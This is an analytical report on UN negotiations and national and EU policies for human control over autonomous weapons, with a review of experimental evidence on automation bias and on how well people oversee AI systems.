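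Norway's reading works well for missile defence. The crew can judge in advance that anything approaching at that speed is a missile, and they have no new facts to consider a few seconds later. In the valley, though, a family in a farm truck might drive in half an hour after the launch. Norway cited the duty of constant care in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, and reads that duty as requiring reassessment when circumstances change. An officer whose munition has no radio link can reassess after launch but cannot act on her conclusion. Under Norway's reading, she therefore probably could not use such a munition where civilians are likely to appear.

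Türkiye joined the consensus after putting its own interpretation on record. In its view, "control and human judgment" does not set a legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law or require constant direct control. If other states later try to hold Türkiye to a stricter meaning, it can point to this statement.

### Limits on targets, time, area and scale

The draft that delegates debated in the last week also listed measures for putting control into practice. Users should be able to limit the types of target and the duration, geographical area and scale of the operation, as the officer did when she sent her munition into the valley.

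Earlier versions had also mentioned the number of engagements, or how many attacks a system may make by itself. The chair thought "scale" covered this, but Norway, Nigeria and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, wanted it restored. Norway explained that limiting the number of engagements before someone has to renew the authorisation is a practical way to keep results in line with what the commander intended. With such a numerical limit, which "scale" does not provide, an officer who launches thirty munitions might, for example, have them stop after five strikes until she has looked at what they hit.

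States also disagreed on whether the measures were mandatory. Israel wanted to add "where appropriate" and present them as examples that might help in some circumstances, and Canada did not regard them as cumulative obligations. Bangladesh feared that such wording would make essential safeguards optional. The ICRC argued that all the measures are necessary and already very general, since they set no maximum area or time and require only that a user be able to impose limits. Norway praised the chair's opening line because it made the measures neither mandatory nor optional. That may have been good diplomacy, but a military lawyer advising an officer before launch needs to know whether the measures are mandatory.

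Human Rights Watch supported draft wording on intervention under which only a human could change a system's targets and mission, and someone could deactivate or neutralise it. Israel objected to the first part, arguing that a system may lawfully update itself within limits that people set in advance. It proposed forbidding only changes that would violate humanitarian law. Under that version, a munition could switch targets from launchers to supply trucks in flight without human approval, if the trucks were lawful targets. Türkiye said it understood the agreed clause to allow autonomous functions, including self-protection and navigation, within a mission that a person had authorised.

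### What the last drafts lost

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blames Russia, the United States and others for insisting on late changes that weakened the text.

| Subject | Earlier drafts | Final report |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the weapon | Predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable | Its use and expected effects can be understood |
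| Making, acquiring or transferring weapons that cannot be used lawfully | States "shall refrain" | Removed |
| Applicable law | International law, in particular humanitarian law | International law applicable in armed conflict |
| Ethical considerations | Mentioned | Removed |

The first row matters most for control. An older version required effects to be predictable and explainable "to those responsible for their use". The December text dropped this requirement, and Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) objected. The July draft brought the four terms back in another form, and the final report removed them again. On 3 September, according to another United Nations transcript, In den Bosch explained that nobody can guarantee that people will understand a system, only that it can be understood. That is a fair point about people,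 but a weapon that its engineers can understand in a laboratory may still surprise the officer who launches it.

He removed the duty not to make or transfer unlawful weapons because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might have weakened obligations that states already have. He suggested that the duty could return in later negotiations. Human Rights Watch says the change in the third row limits the wording to humanitarian law alone. That seems too pessimistic, since Norway understood the new wording to include human rights law where it applies in war.

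### The Red Cross position

The ICRC told the group that existing humanitarian law requires people to control a weapon's *effects* in a specific attack, which means being able to anticipate, direct and limit those effects. It does not demand that a person directly control every autonomous weapon. It still wants a treaty because it considers some weapons too dangerous even with this control over their effects.

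The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not risk attacking civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. It also expects that police forces, armed groups or criminals would acquire them.

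The ICRC would limit all other autonomous weapons to targets that are military "by nature", such as tanks, missiles and warships. A tank is always a military target, whereas a civilian bus becomes one if it carries troops but may be an ordinary bus again by the time the munition finds it. Under these rules, the officer could still send her munition after rocket launchers, but a commander could not let a drone choose which armed people to attack. The proposed ban is also clearer about tanks than the European Defence Fund's condition on "strikes against humans", because a weapon that recognises only tanks has no human target profile.

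The final week's drafts included neither rule. Earlier versions of the rolling text had contained the restriction to military objects by nature, but the chair had since removed it.

### Is existing law enough?

Russia, the United States and Israel oppose new binding rules and agree that humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons. Whatever weapon a commander uses, she must distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid excessive civilian harm and take precautions. Using a weapon that cannot meet these requirements is already illegal, and the three states see no reason to further restrict one that can. Israel wanted the group's text to focus on compliance with the law, not on the decision process behind it. It regards human judgement and control as possible ways to comply, not as separate legal requirements.

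Russia said at a preparatory meeting in September that autonomous weapons have big advantages and could reduce harm, according to the meeting transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. It accepts that human control helps ensure compliance with the law but wants each state to choose its own form of control. According to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), critics attribute Russian and American opposition to the fact that both countries develop such weapons and want fewer restrictions.

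The main reply is that humanitarian law states what people must achieve in an attack but not how much control they need to achieve it. Suppose one army lets the munition circle for ten minutes with an operator watching, and another lets it circle for six hours unwatched. Each can claim that it took all feasible precautions. If both munitions hit only launchers, the law as Israel reads it gives no reason to prefer the first arrangement. If the second munition hits the farm truck, an investigator has no agreed figure to compare the six hours with, as under British policy.

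The other difficulty is responsibility. In an interview reported by ThePrint in March 2026, In den Bosch said that states that want new rules see gaps in accountability because humanitarian law places obligations on states and people, not machines. Defenders of the existing law can answer that a commander remains responsible for a weapon she launches, but this is harder to argue if she had no way to understand its software.

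The group's text would only partly solve these problems even if it became a treaty. The measures set no maximum time or area, as the ICRC acknowledged. According to a Lieber Institute post, the final report does little more than restate existing humanitarian law. The list of measures would at least give the investigator specific questions to ask, such as whether the officer set a time limit and whether anyone could have switched the munition off, but the states had not settled what standard the answers must meet.

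### The Review Conference of November 2026

The parties considered the report at their Seventh Review Conference, which began on 16 November. By September, Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour of negotiating a binding treaty, including 70 parties to the Convention, a majority of its members. A year earlier, a group of 42 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reported that nearly 100 states wanted binding rules by November. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), citing *The Guardian*, reported more than 100 and listed Ukraine, which is fighting a war with drones, among the states that supported or would accept a protocol.

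These states argued that the technology was spreading faster than diplomats could reach agreement. At the September meeting, Austria called for legal clarity in place of a "myriad" of national interpretations and warned that another mandate only for discussion would not settle the open questions. Together with Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, it proposed that the conference start negotiations.

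Russian objections to the procedure forced the cancellation of several formal meetings during the week. The final bargaining lasted until after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, told reporters that some delegations refused to accept the word "negotiate". The parties agreed instead to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028.

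The mandate leaves the instrument's legal nature open. The expert group can recommend that it become a binding protocol, Anews reports, and Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said that the path to one was "not closed". The new mandate goes further than the old one because the group can now develop a whole instrument instead of a list of elements. But as long as the parties decide by consensus, the United States or Russia can block a binding protocol in 2028, as they could in 2026. The ICRC had asked for negotiations in 2027 and regretted what it saw as a missed opportunity.

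### The General Assembly

In October 2026 the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution on autonomous weapons. The ICRC said that 163 states had used it to call for negotiations on an instrument. Support was similar on 2 December 2024, when the full Assembly adopted a resolution by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions (Perrin, 2025, *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems & International Law*). Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it.

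The figure of 163 is much higher than the roughly 100 states that wanted binding rules in Geneva, perhaps because "an instrument" need not be a treaty. Assembly resolutions do not bind states, but the Assembly votes by majority, so a single country cannot stop it from starting treaty negotiations. States used this route in 2013 to adopt the Arms Trade Treaty after Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on it.

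Russia and Türkiye want to keep discussion of autonomous weapons under the Convention, and Russia argues that discussing them elsewhere would be counterproductive. A treaty that the Assembly adopted over their objections would not bind them unless they joined. It could still put pressure on them if most other countries stopped buying such weapons, but it would probably do little for civilians in a war where neither side had joined.

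### Declarations outside the UN

In Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, a SIPRI researcher argues that governments have options besides a treaty. Several have signed non-binding declarations on military AI in general.

The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and revised it that November. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but Russia and China have not. The endorsing states commit to train staff to understand a system's limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias. They also commit to safeguards, such as the ability to detect unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate a system. The wording of these safeguards is nearly the same as that of NATO's principle of governability. The declaration does not require human control over individual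 attacks. Its first version included a commitment to keep humans in control of decisions on using nuclear weapons, which the revision omits.

The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on "Responsible AI in the Military Domain" (REAIM). The first, in The Hague in 2023, produced a general call to action that both the United States and China supported. In Seoul in 2024, about 60 countries, but not China, endorsed a more detailed "Blueprint for Action", which restored the point about nuclear weapons. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only about a third of the countries present signed the final document, and neither the United States nor China did.

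## What each text demands, and which property it refers to

Each of the five main texts on human control combines several demands in one phrase, and a person can meet some of them but not others. For example, an officer may understand a targeting program well but have only four seconds to use what she knows. The table splits control into eight properties. "Explicit" means that the text names the property, and "implied" means that people could hardly comply with the text without it. The British phrases come from the 2022 policy, parts of which Boardman and McNeish quote. The UN phrases come mainly from a United Nations transcript in which the chair summarizes the September 2026 report.

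| Property | Article 14 | NATO's principles | US directive | UK policy | UN text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the system | Explicit: "capacities and limitations" | Explicit: "appropriately understandable" | Explicit: "readily understandable to trained operators" | Explicit: "appropriately understood" | Explicit: "can be understood" |
| Understanding of the situation | Implied: "in any particular situation" | Implied: "judgment and care" | Implied: "human judgment over the use of force" | Implied: "human judgement over their outcomes" | Implied: "in different circumstances" |
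| Time to decide | Implied: "effectively overseen" | Implied: "judgment and care" | Implied: "human judgment" | Implied: "human judgement" | Implied: "human judgment" |
| Power to intervene or stop | Explicit: "stop" button | Explicit: "disengagement or deactivation" | Explicit: "activate and deactivate" | Implied: "human control" | Explicit in late drafts: deactivation |
| Predictability | Implied: "unexpected performance" | Implied: "well-defined use cases" | Explicit: "function as anticipated" | Implied: "reliable" | Implied: "anticipated effects" |
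| Resistance to over-reliance | Explicit: "automation bias" | Absent | Absent | Absent | At least implied: safeguards on "bias" |
| Traceability | Absent, but Article 12 requires logs | Explicit: "traceability" | Implied: AI must follow the department's ethical principles, which include "traceable" | Implied: "clear and consistent articulation" of how people exercise control | Absent: states removed "traceable" |
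| Accountable person with authority | Explicit only for biometric matches: "competence, training and authority" | Explicit for responsibility, absent for authority | Implied: duties for "persons who authorize the use" | Explicit for responsibility, implied for authority | Explicit for responsibility, implied for authority |

### What the texts name and what they leave out

Understanding of the system is the only property that all five texts mention, but their requirements differ. NATO and the UN group require the system itself to be understandable. The American directive requires it to be understandable to trained operators. Article 14 requires the provider to enable overseers to understand it. British policy goes furthest, requiring that relevant people have actually understood the system. A system with an excellent manual might therefore meet NATO's wording but not the British requirement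 if no officer had read the manual.

None of the five texts mentions the time a person has to decide. The directive and the UN text mention time only to limit how long the weapon may operate. A munition could stay within a 40-minute limit while its operator has two seconds to assess each target. NATO's researchers did include decision time in their working description of control.

Article 14 names automation bias, but the three defence policies do not. NATO's principle on bias concerns applications and data. According to a United Nations transcript, Armenia welcomed the September draft's safeguards on bias at the UN talks. Such safeguards could cover an operator's bias as well as bias in the training data. In its 2023 Political Declaration on military AI, the American government promised other states that it would reduce the risk of automation bias, but its own directive, revised the same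 year, does not mention it.

Predictability can refer to the system or to its effects, and the July 2026 UN draft covered both. As the ICRC describes it, paragraph 32 banned the use of autonomous weapons if people could not anticipate and limit their effects in an attack, while paragraph 39(c) required the weapon's operation to be predictable. If a munition picks erratically among ten rocket launchers in an empty desert, its operator cannot predict which one it will hit, but can predict that it will destroy one launcher and kill no civilians. In a town, the same erratic behaviour could kill a family. The states dropped predictability from the final report but kept restrictions on weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law, so a commander now has to infer how predictable a weapon must be from where she uses it.

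Most of the explicit entries concern things that engineers can build or test before anyone uses the system, such as a stop function or a log. Understanding and resistance to over-reliance are properties of people, although a good screen helps with both. Time and authority depend mainly on the organisation, which decides how many systems one officer watches and whether her superiors support her when she rejects a strike. The wording on time and authority is the weakest. In Article 14 this is partly because Article 26 separately requires deployers to give overseers authority. NATO's principles have no equivalent provision, so an officer can be responsible for a system without having the power to control it.

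### Kwik's framework as a check

The eight properties are one way to divide up control, and another writer might choose differently. The legal scholar Kwik (2022), in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, looked for common ground in the literature on autonomous weapons and arrived at five elements:

- Awareness: the controller knows the weapon and the surroundings in which it will operate.
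- Weaponeering: she chooses a weapon, and settings for it, that suit the target.
- Context control: she limits the circumstances in which the weapon operates, such as the area and the time.
- Predictability: she can foresee what the weapon will do there.
- Accountability: somebody can answer for the result.

The elements depend on each other. Awareness informs the choice of weapon and the limits on its use, and awareness and context control together make prediction possible. Accountability comes last because it depends on the others. Kwik quotes a warning that if a weapon is unpredictable, the people who programmed or launched it may lack the knowledge or intent required for a war crime conviction.

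Three of the table's rows (understanding of the system, understanding of the situation and resistance to over-reliance) fall under awareness, one of Kwik's five elements. Kwik treats automation bias as one way awareness can fail, because a controller who overestimates the AI's accuracy does not really know her weapon. A text that scores well on all three rows may therefore ensure only one of the five elements.

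The framework also covers weaponeering and context control, which have no rows in the table. The weapons texts are stronger than Article 14 on context control. The directive, the UN drafts and British policy all provide for limits set in advance, while NATO's defined use cases are looser. Article 14 requires the provider to consider the intended purpose and lets the overseer decide not to use the system, but it sets no comparable limits, such as confining a recruitment tool to certain vacancies or hours.

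Kwik's list does not include time to decide or the power to stop as separate elements. That suits a commander who plans an attack the day before, but an operator who must react to a radar warning needs both, so the table lists them separately.

### "Effective", "appropriate", "meaningful" and "context-appropriate"

Boardman and McNeish list five adjectives and nine nouns that people use for human control over weapons, which combine into 45 phrases, from "meaningful human control" to "sufficient human supervision". The noun can matter more than the adjective. In March 2026, according to the Lieber Institute, the American delegation at the UN refused "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". Without the words "good faith", this is almost NATO's phrase. A commander can act in good faith and still be wrong about everything important, so a test of good faith would depend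 more on her honesty than on her control of the weapon.

"Effective" describes a result. Article 14 also states that oversight should reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so an investigator can compare the result with that aim.

"Appropriate" means suited to a purpose, and whether something is suited depends on who judges it. NATO and the Pentagon rely on the word most, but it also appears in Article 14 of the EU AI Act. The article's first paragraph, as reproduced in DATUREX's *Art. 14 AI Act*, requires "appropriate human-machine interface tools". It states that the tools are for effective oversight, which limits how minimal a provider can make them and still call them appropriate.

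The word "meaningful" sets a minimum standard for human control. Someone who fires whenever a light bulb goes on does not meet it, but people who agree on that case can disagree about almost every real weapon.

"Context-appropriate" lets the required level of control vary with the circumstances. In May 2025 the chair of the UN group asked delegations two questions that a definition would have answered: whether control could come before activation, and which factors should decide how much is required and when (Varella, 2025, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*).

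The UN group's final phrase, "control and human judgment", has no adjective like "meaningful" to set the level of control. Control and judgment are meant to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict, so the required level is whatever compliance takes. Peace groups had anticipated this change. The list of side events published by UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, includes a discussion in the final week with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title.

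How strict the same adjective is can depend on who interprets it and when. Under Article 14, the provider sets the level of oversight while designing the product, but a national authority can disagree after the sale, and a court can overrule both. In the United States, three senior officials decide for weapons that need review, once before development and again before use. Each NATO ally decides for itself. In Britain, the defence ministry's project teams decide throughout a system's life, and a commander may have to decide again when it is used. Under the UN text, each government would decide, probably on the advice of its military lawyers.

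The AI Act gives an outsider the best chance of noticing a failure, because an authority can demand documents and test the product. The authority would still have to argue that the oversight was ineffective, as the Act sets no threshold for effectiveness. American reviews can stay secret, and a notice to Congress that officials waived a review does not show how good the operator's judgement was. Under the other three texts, an outsider could probably prove only extreme failures.

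Requirements for a specific number of people are the easiest to check. *EU AI Act human oversight* points out that the Act sets such a number only for the double check on biometric matches. An auditor can count two confirmations, or three signatures on an American approval, but neither count shows that anyone looked carefully.

### Is vague wording a mistake?

There are good reasons to leave the level open. A ten-second minimum for every operator would be too long for missile defence and far too short for deciding whether to bomb a building. It would also tempt designers to provide only the minimum. Vague wording stays applicable for longer, which matters for weapons that nobody has built yet. Law often uses such terms, as with the "excessive" civilian harm that a commander must avoid.

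Vague words are also easier to agree on. In a working paper published by the United Nations (2025), a group of states noted "growing convergence" around "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The American government, which opposes a treaty, accepted the 2026 text after seeking flexibility on human judgement (Reuters, *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*). States would probably not have agreed on a text with a fixed threshold.

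The agreement can be shallow, though. States replaced the phrase less than a year after noting the convergence. The drafts also became less clear about the consequences of lacking control. The November 2024 draft banned the use of weapons that operate without context-appropriate control and judgement, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. By January 2026, Human Rights Watch was objecting that the draft did not make clear that a lack of such control warranted a ban. On China's position, Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* describes an approach that keeps a "rhetorical commitment to human control" and leaves ample room for interpretation, so a government that takes this approach can endorse every phrase in the table without changing its weapons.

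Vague requirements also shift risk onto the officers who carry out strikes. An officer who does not know how much checking is "appropriate" has to guess, and investigators who already know what she hit later judge whether she checked enough. A clear minimum would protect her as well as civilians, because she could refuse to strike with less checking than it requires.

Whether vague wording works depends largely on whether some institution will make it more precise. Military manuals and trials have given "excessive" some content. The European standard on oversight, authorities and eventually judges may do the same for "effective". American reviewers may develop a consistent reading of "appropriate", but if they keep their decisions secret, other armies and the public cannot learn from them. NATO has published no interpretation of its own word, and no court or inspectorate applies the UN text.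 The same vagueness is therefore much easier to defend in Article 14 than in NATO's principles.

As a compromise, a government could keep the word "appropriate" but specify that it requires time, information and a working way to intervene, and let each project set the figures. Human Rights Watch told the UN group that the description of control matters more than the term.

### An air-defence battery in automatic mode

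Suppose a battery protects an air base and fires automatically unless the operator aborts. Its radar detects a friendly jet with a broken transponder 10 kilometres away, approaching at 500 metres per second, and the software labels it a missile. The jet will arrive in 20 seconds, and the battery has to launch its interceptor at least 12 seconds before then, which leaves the operator 8 seconds to abort. She needs 2 seconds to notice the alert, 6 to check the list of friendly flights and 1 to press the button, so she is one second too late to stop the launch.

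NATO's principles and British policy cover all military AI, including the battery. Article 14 does not apply to the battery, which is military, but is still a useful standard to judge it against. The American directive covers the battery but probably exempts it from senior review, because it defends a staffed base and is meant to engage only missiles. The exemption removes a review of the risk to people who are not targets, even though the battery's most likely fatal mistake is hitting a crewed aircraft. The Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* lists whether to include existing defensive systems among the controversial points in the UN talks on a definition.

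Article 14 would require the most during the eight seconds themselves. Its provisions on interpreting output and automation bias would favour a screen that shows friendly flights beside the track and highlights any doubt about the label. If this cut the check from six seconds to three, the operator would need six seconds in total and could save the pilot. The stop function would have to leave the battery in a safe state, which here presumably means cancelling one interceptor without switching off the base's defences.

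The directive's realistic tests should reveal the missing second, and its rules on screens would help the operator see which actions are her own. NATO would ask for a way to disengage but does not say how quickly it must work. An automatic check that blocks fire along the jets' usual route home might satisfy the duty to detect and avoid unintended consequences.

British policy, in the passage Boardman and McNeish quote, requires a clear account of how people exercise control and of "the nature and limitations of that control". It might not require an abort button, but the ministry would have to acknowledge that the operator cannot stop a mistaken launch against an object this fast, and explain where people do have control.

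The UN text accepts indirect control, so the crew could exercise control before switching on the automatic mode. Norway's argument that missile crews have nothing new to consider in the last seconds depends on the assumption that anything so fast is a missile, but the jet is an exception. The crew could make that assumption more reliable by ordering returning pilots to fly below 400 metres per second and limiting automatic fire to faster objects. An object travelling at 400 metres per second takes 25 seconds to arrive, which leaves the operator 13 seconds to decide, four more than she needs. The UN drafts' limits on types of target suggest such a rule, but none of the five texts clearly requires it.

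If the battery shot down the jet, an American investigator could ask for the test reports and check whether anyone had timed an operator. A British investigator could compare the ministry's account of its control with what happened. An investigator relying only on NATO's principles would find that the battery had an abort button and a person responsible for it, but could check little else.

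## Evidence on how well people oversee AI systems

A law can give an overseer a stop button and the authority to press it, but the overseer still has to notice when something is wrong. In experiments, people often miss an AI system's mistakes and also reject many of its correct outputs. Results vary with the task, and researchers have tested far fewer soldiers than civilians.

### Mistakes that look right

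*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports an experiment in which 36 people each oversaw AI agents on six tasks over two rounds. In two of the tasks, the agent's work contained a silent defect, one that gives no obvious sign of failure. People resolved the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round (28%) and in 18 of 35 in the second (51%). The experimenters randomised which tasks came in which round, so the improvement is not explained by the second round always having the easier tasks.

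People can evidently get better at catching silent defects within one session, but participants still missed almost half of them in the second round. Those who often delegated long tasks to AI did no better than the rest, so a firm can't assume that its heaviest AI users will be its best overseers. With only 36 tasks, the true share of defects caught in the first round could plausibly be anywhere from about 16% to 44%.

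Many organisations plan to let an AI system handle the easy cases and send the doubtful ones to a person. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 items on which the AI had low confidence, and the AI got 76 of them wrong. People who saw its suggestions adopted 77% of the correct ones and 61% of the wrong ones, so they could tell good advice from bad, but only slightly. When they rejected a wrong suggestion, they gave the correct answer only 29% of the time. This matters more for a recruiter, who must produce a better ranking after rejecting a bad one, than for someone with a stop button, who can halt a system without knowing what it should have done.

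Doctors make similar mistakes. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites a randomised study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. The study attributed 45.5% of the errors made with AI help to automation bias, or trusting the AI too much. This is a share of the errors, so it does not show that the AI made diagnosis worse. For example, if AI help had cut the errors from 100 to 44, patients would have benefited even if 20 of those 44 came from automation bias.

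*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* treats the result as a failure of Article 14's clause on automation bias. This overstates the finding, because the clause does not yet apply and nothing suggests that the clinicians had the safeguards it calls for. The study does show how much automation bias those safeguards would have to counter.

### Hiring and lending with a biased AI

The best test of a situation like the recruiter's comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

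The researchers first had 528 members of the public act as applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for work, and decided how much of a loan to repay. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI. The "fair" AI ignored gender and nationality, while the "generic" AI took both into account and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

Each professional then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. One group had no AI, another had the fair AI and a third had the generic AI. The professionals earned more if the applicant they picked did well.

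The people with the generic AI had two of the aids that a provider might offer under Article 14. They received a warning that relying on this AI could lead them to discriminate, and they saw an explanation in the form of a grade for each characteristic, so the screen might show that an applicant had gained points for being male. They followed the generic AI, which was discriminatory, as readily as others followed the fair one. The warning may still have had some effect, but the experiment had no group without it for comparison.

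Without AI, the professionals somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared when they used the fair AI, while the generic AI led them to discriminate against women and Italians. The fair AI did not remove their existing bias over nationality.

The professionals often overruled the AI. Even when it graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe their result as algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. But the AI still shifted the results for whole groups of applicants, so discrimination got through despite the frequent overrides. Anyone who relies on the override rate to judge oversight could miss this.

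In follow-up interviews with 13 volunteers, participants said they saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for better guidance on when to override the AI, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that organisations should stop relying on individual overseers and build a wider system that includes showing decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

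The experiment tested only part of what Article 14 requires. The professionals had to choose one of two people for a few euros. They could not report the AI, suspend it or look at its choices across hundreds of applicants, where a pattern of discrimination becomes visible.

### Two heads are not always better

The most cited meta-analysis of these experiments, by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), covers more than a hundred studies. According to the summary in *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026), people and AI working together did significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses came in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. Where the AI outperformed the person, adding the person made the result worse; otherwise, the combination did better than either alone.

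This complicates oversight, because the better a system becomes, the more likely its overseer is to change a correct answer to a wrong one. But comparing a team with its better member is a demanding test, since the team can fall short and still do much better than the person would have done alone.

Average accuracy is also a poor measure of safety. An AI tool might read 1,000 scans and make 30 mistakes, three of which would be fatal. If a doctor checking its work caught those three but wrongly overruled ten minor findings, together they would make 37 mistakes, more than the AI alone, but none of them fatal. Article 14 aims to reduce risks, so a study that counts all mistakes equally cannot show whether oversight is worth having.

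### Explanations and other aids

Providers are most likely to offer an explanation, because Article 14 calls for output that people can interpret. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that explanations and transparency do not guarantee that people understand a system or intervene reliably. They cite an experiment on personnel selection in which explanations did not reduce the harm from incorrect advice. Another study they cite found that physicians reviewing X-rays outside their specialty benefited from explained advice when the advice was correct. A persuasive explanation may only make people more willing to accept the advice, whether or not it is correct.

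Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, report that training people and showing them confidence scores have helped in some studies but not consistently. They are more hopeful about designs that change the person's task. In one, the AI proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with a guaranteed probability, say 95%. If the set has one answer, the system decides alone, and if it has several, a person picks from them. For certain tasks, this combination was more accurate when people had to stay within the set.

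In about one case in twenty, the right answer would not be in the set. A person limited to the set could not correct the mistake, and when the set has only one answer, nobody reviews the case. A provider of a high-risk system would have to let the overseer choose an answer outside the set, which might reduce accuracy somewhat.

### Cadets and civilians identify aircraft

In the main experiments on military decisions, a person sees an aircraft for seven or ten seconds and decides from the shape of its wings and tail whether it is friendly or hostile. An AI system or a human analyst then gives a recommendation, which is wrong about half the time, and the person can keep or change their first answer.

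In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave this task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education who had done it three years earlier. The middle rows of the table show shares of the easier trials they analysed, where a careful person could see the right answer. The last row shows their statistical estimate for trials where the AI was wrong.

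| | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Followed wrong AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Rejected correct AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The cadets were misled by wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians. They changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested, and 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. The civilians hardly reacted to this difference. These results give armies a reason to tell operators plainly what a system has been tested on.

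Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and AI training help to explain the gap, but accept that they cannot prove it. Their results leave room for doubt, since neither knowledge of AI nor practice scores predicted who would make the error once they controlled for group membership. The civilians were also right in only 52% of practice rounds, about what guessing would produce, so they had some reason to follow the machine's advice.

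Whatever protected the cadets from bad advice did not make them better at accepting good advice. The figure for accepting good advice is harder to interpret, because some people may have kept their first answer out of self-confidence rather than distrust of the AI.

The civilians came from an earlier survey of 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, used it to test whether a little knowledge of AI is worse than none. People with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to beginners' overconfidence.

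If this is right, a one-hour introduction to AI could make an officer more inclined to rely on it than no course would. But the curve counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so it measures reliance on the AI more directly than it measures error. There is also little data at the upper end of the curve, because only 25 of the 9,000 respondents answered both knowledge questions correctly.

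### How far this carries over to combat

Kahn and colleagues call their study the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. The participants, however, were cadets training to be officers, and none of them was tired, frightened or responsible for anyone's life. The researchers want similar experiments with sergeants, mid-career officers and members of other services.

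Some differences between the experiment and war suggest that operators would perform worse in war. The experiment's AI was wrong about half the time, which gives people good reason to stay alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more errors of this kind when automation is consistently accurate, as a system in service should be. The experiment also could not test omissions, where someone fails to act because the system raised no alarm. A missile crew might trust an empty screen more than a wrong label.

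Other differences could make errors less common in practice. A real crew may train on one system for years, and its members can check each other's work. Staff who plan a strike the day before have far longer than ten seconds. The laboratory results therefore show that these errors happen and can differ between groups, but the cadets' 8.3% cannot serve as an error rate for a headquarters.

### The Patriot and the *Vincennes*

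Accidents provide evidence from real conditions, which experiments lack. In 2003, American Patriot batteries fired on friendly aircraft in two incidents, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn, who cite a 2004 Ministry of Defence report among their sources, attribute the incidents partly to faults in the battery's automated tracking and in the equipment that has to distinguish friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft, and aircraft from missiles.

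They describe a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error by an automated aid. Operators defaulted to the automated settings by established practice, which made it easier for the error to go through. An operator in that position was doing roughly what her organisation expected, so warning her about automation bias would have changed little unless her commanders had also changed the default.

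In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS *Vincennes* made the opposite error and shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. A general rule to trust the machine less, which would have been useful in 2003, would therefore have been harmful in this case.

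These cases show how oversight can fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does. When an operator stops a mistaken launch, there may be no inquiry or news coverage, so the public record contains far more failures than successes.

### How long people look at a target

The best-known claim about rushed approvals comes from the war in Gaza, where early press reports said that Israeli operators had only seconds to decide on a strike after a system called Lavender suggested a target. Kahn and colleagues, citing a later investigation by *The Washington Post*, think this was probably incorrect. In their account, the important factor was the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had agreed to accept as part of the rules of engagement.

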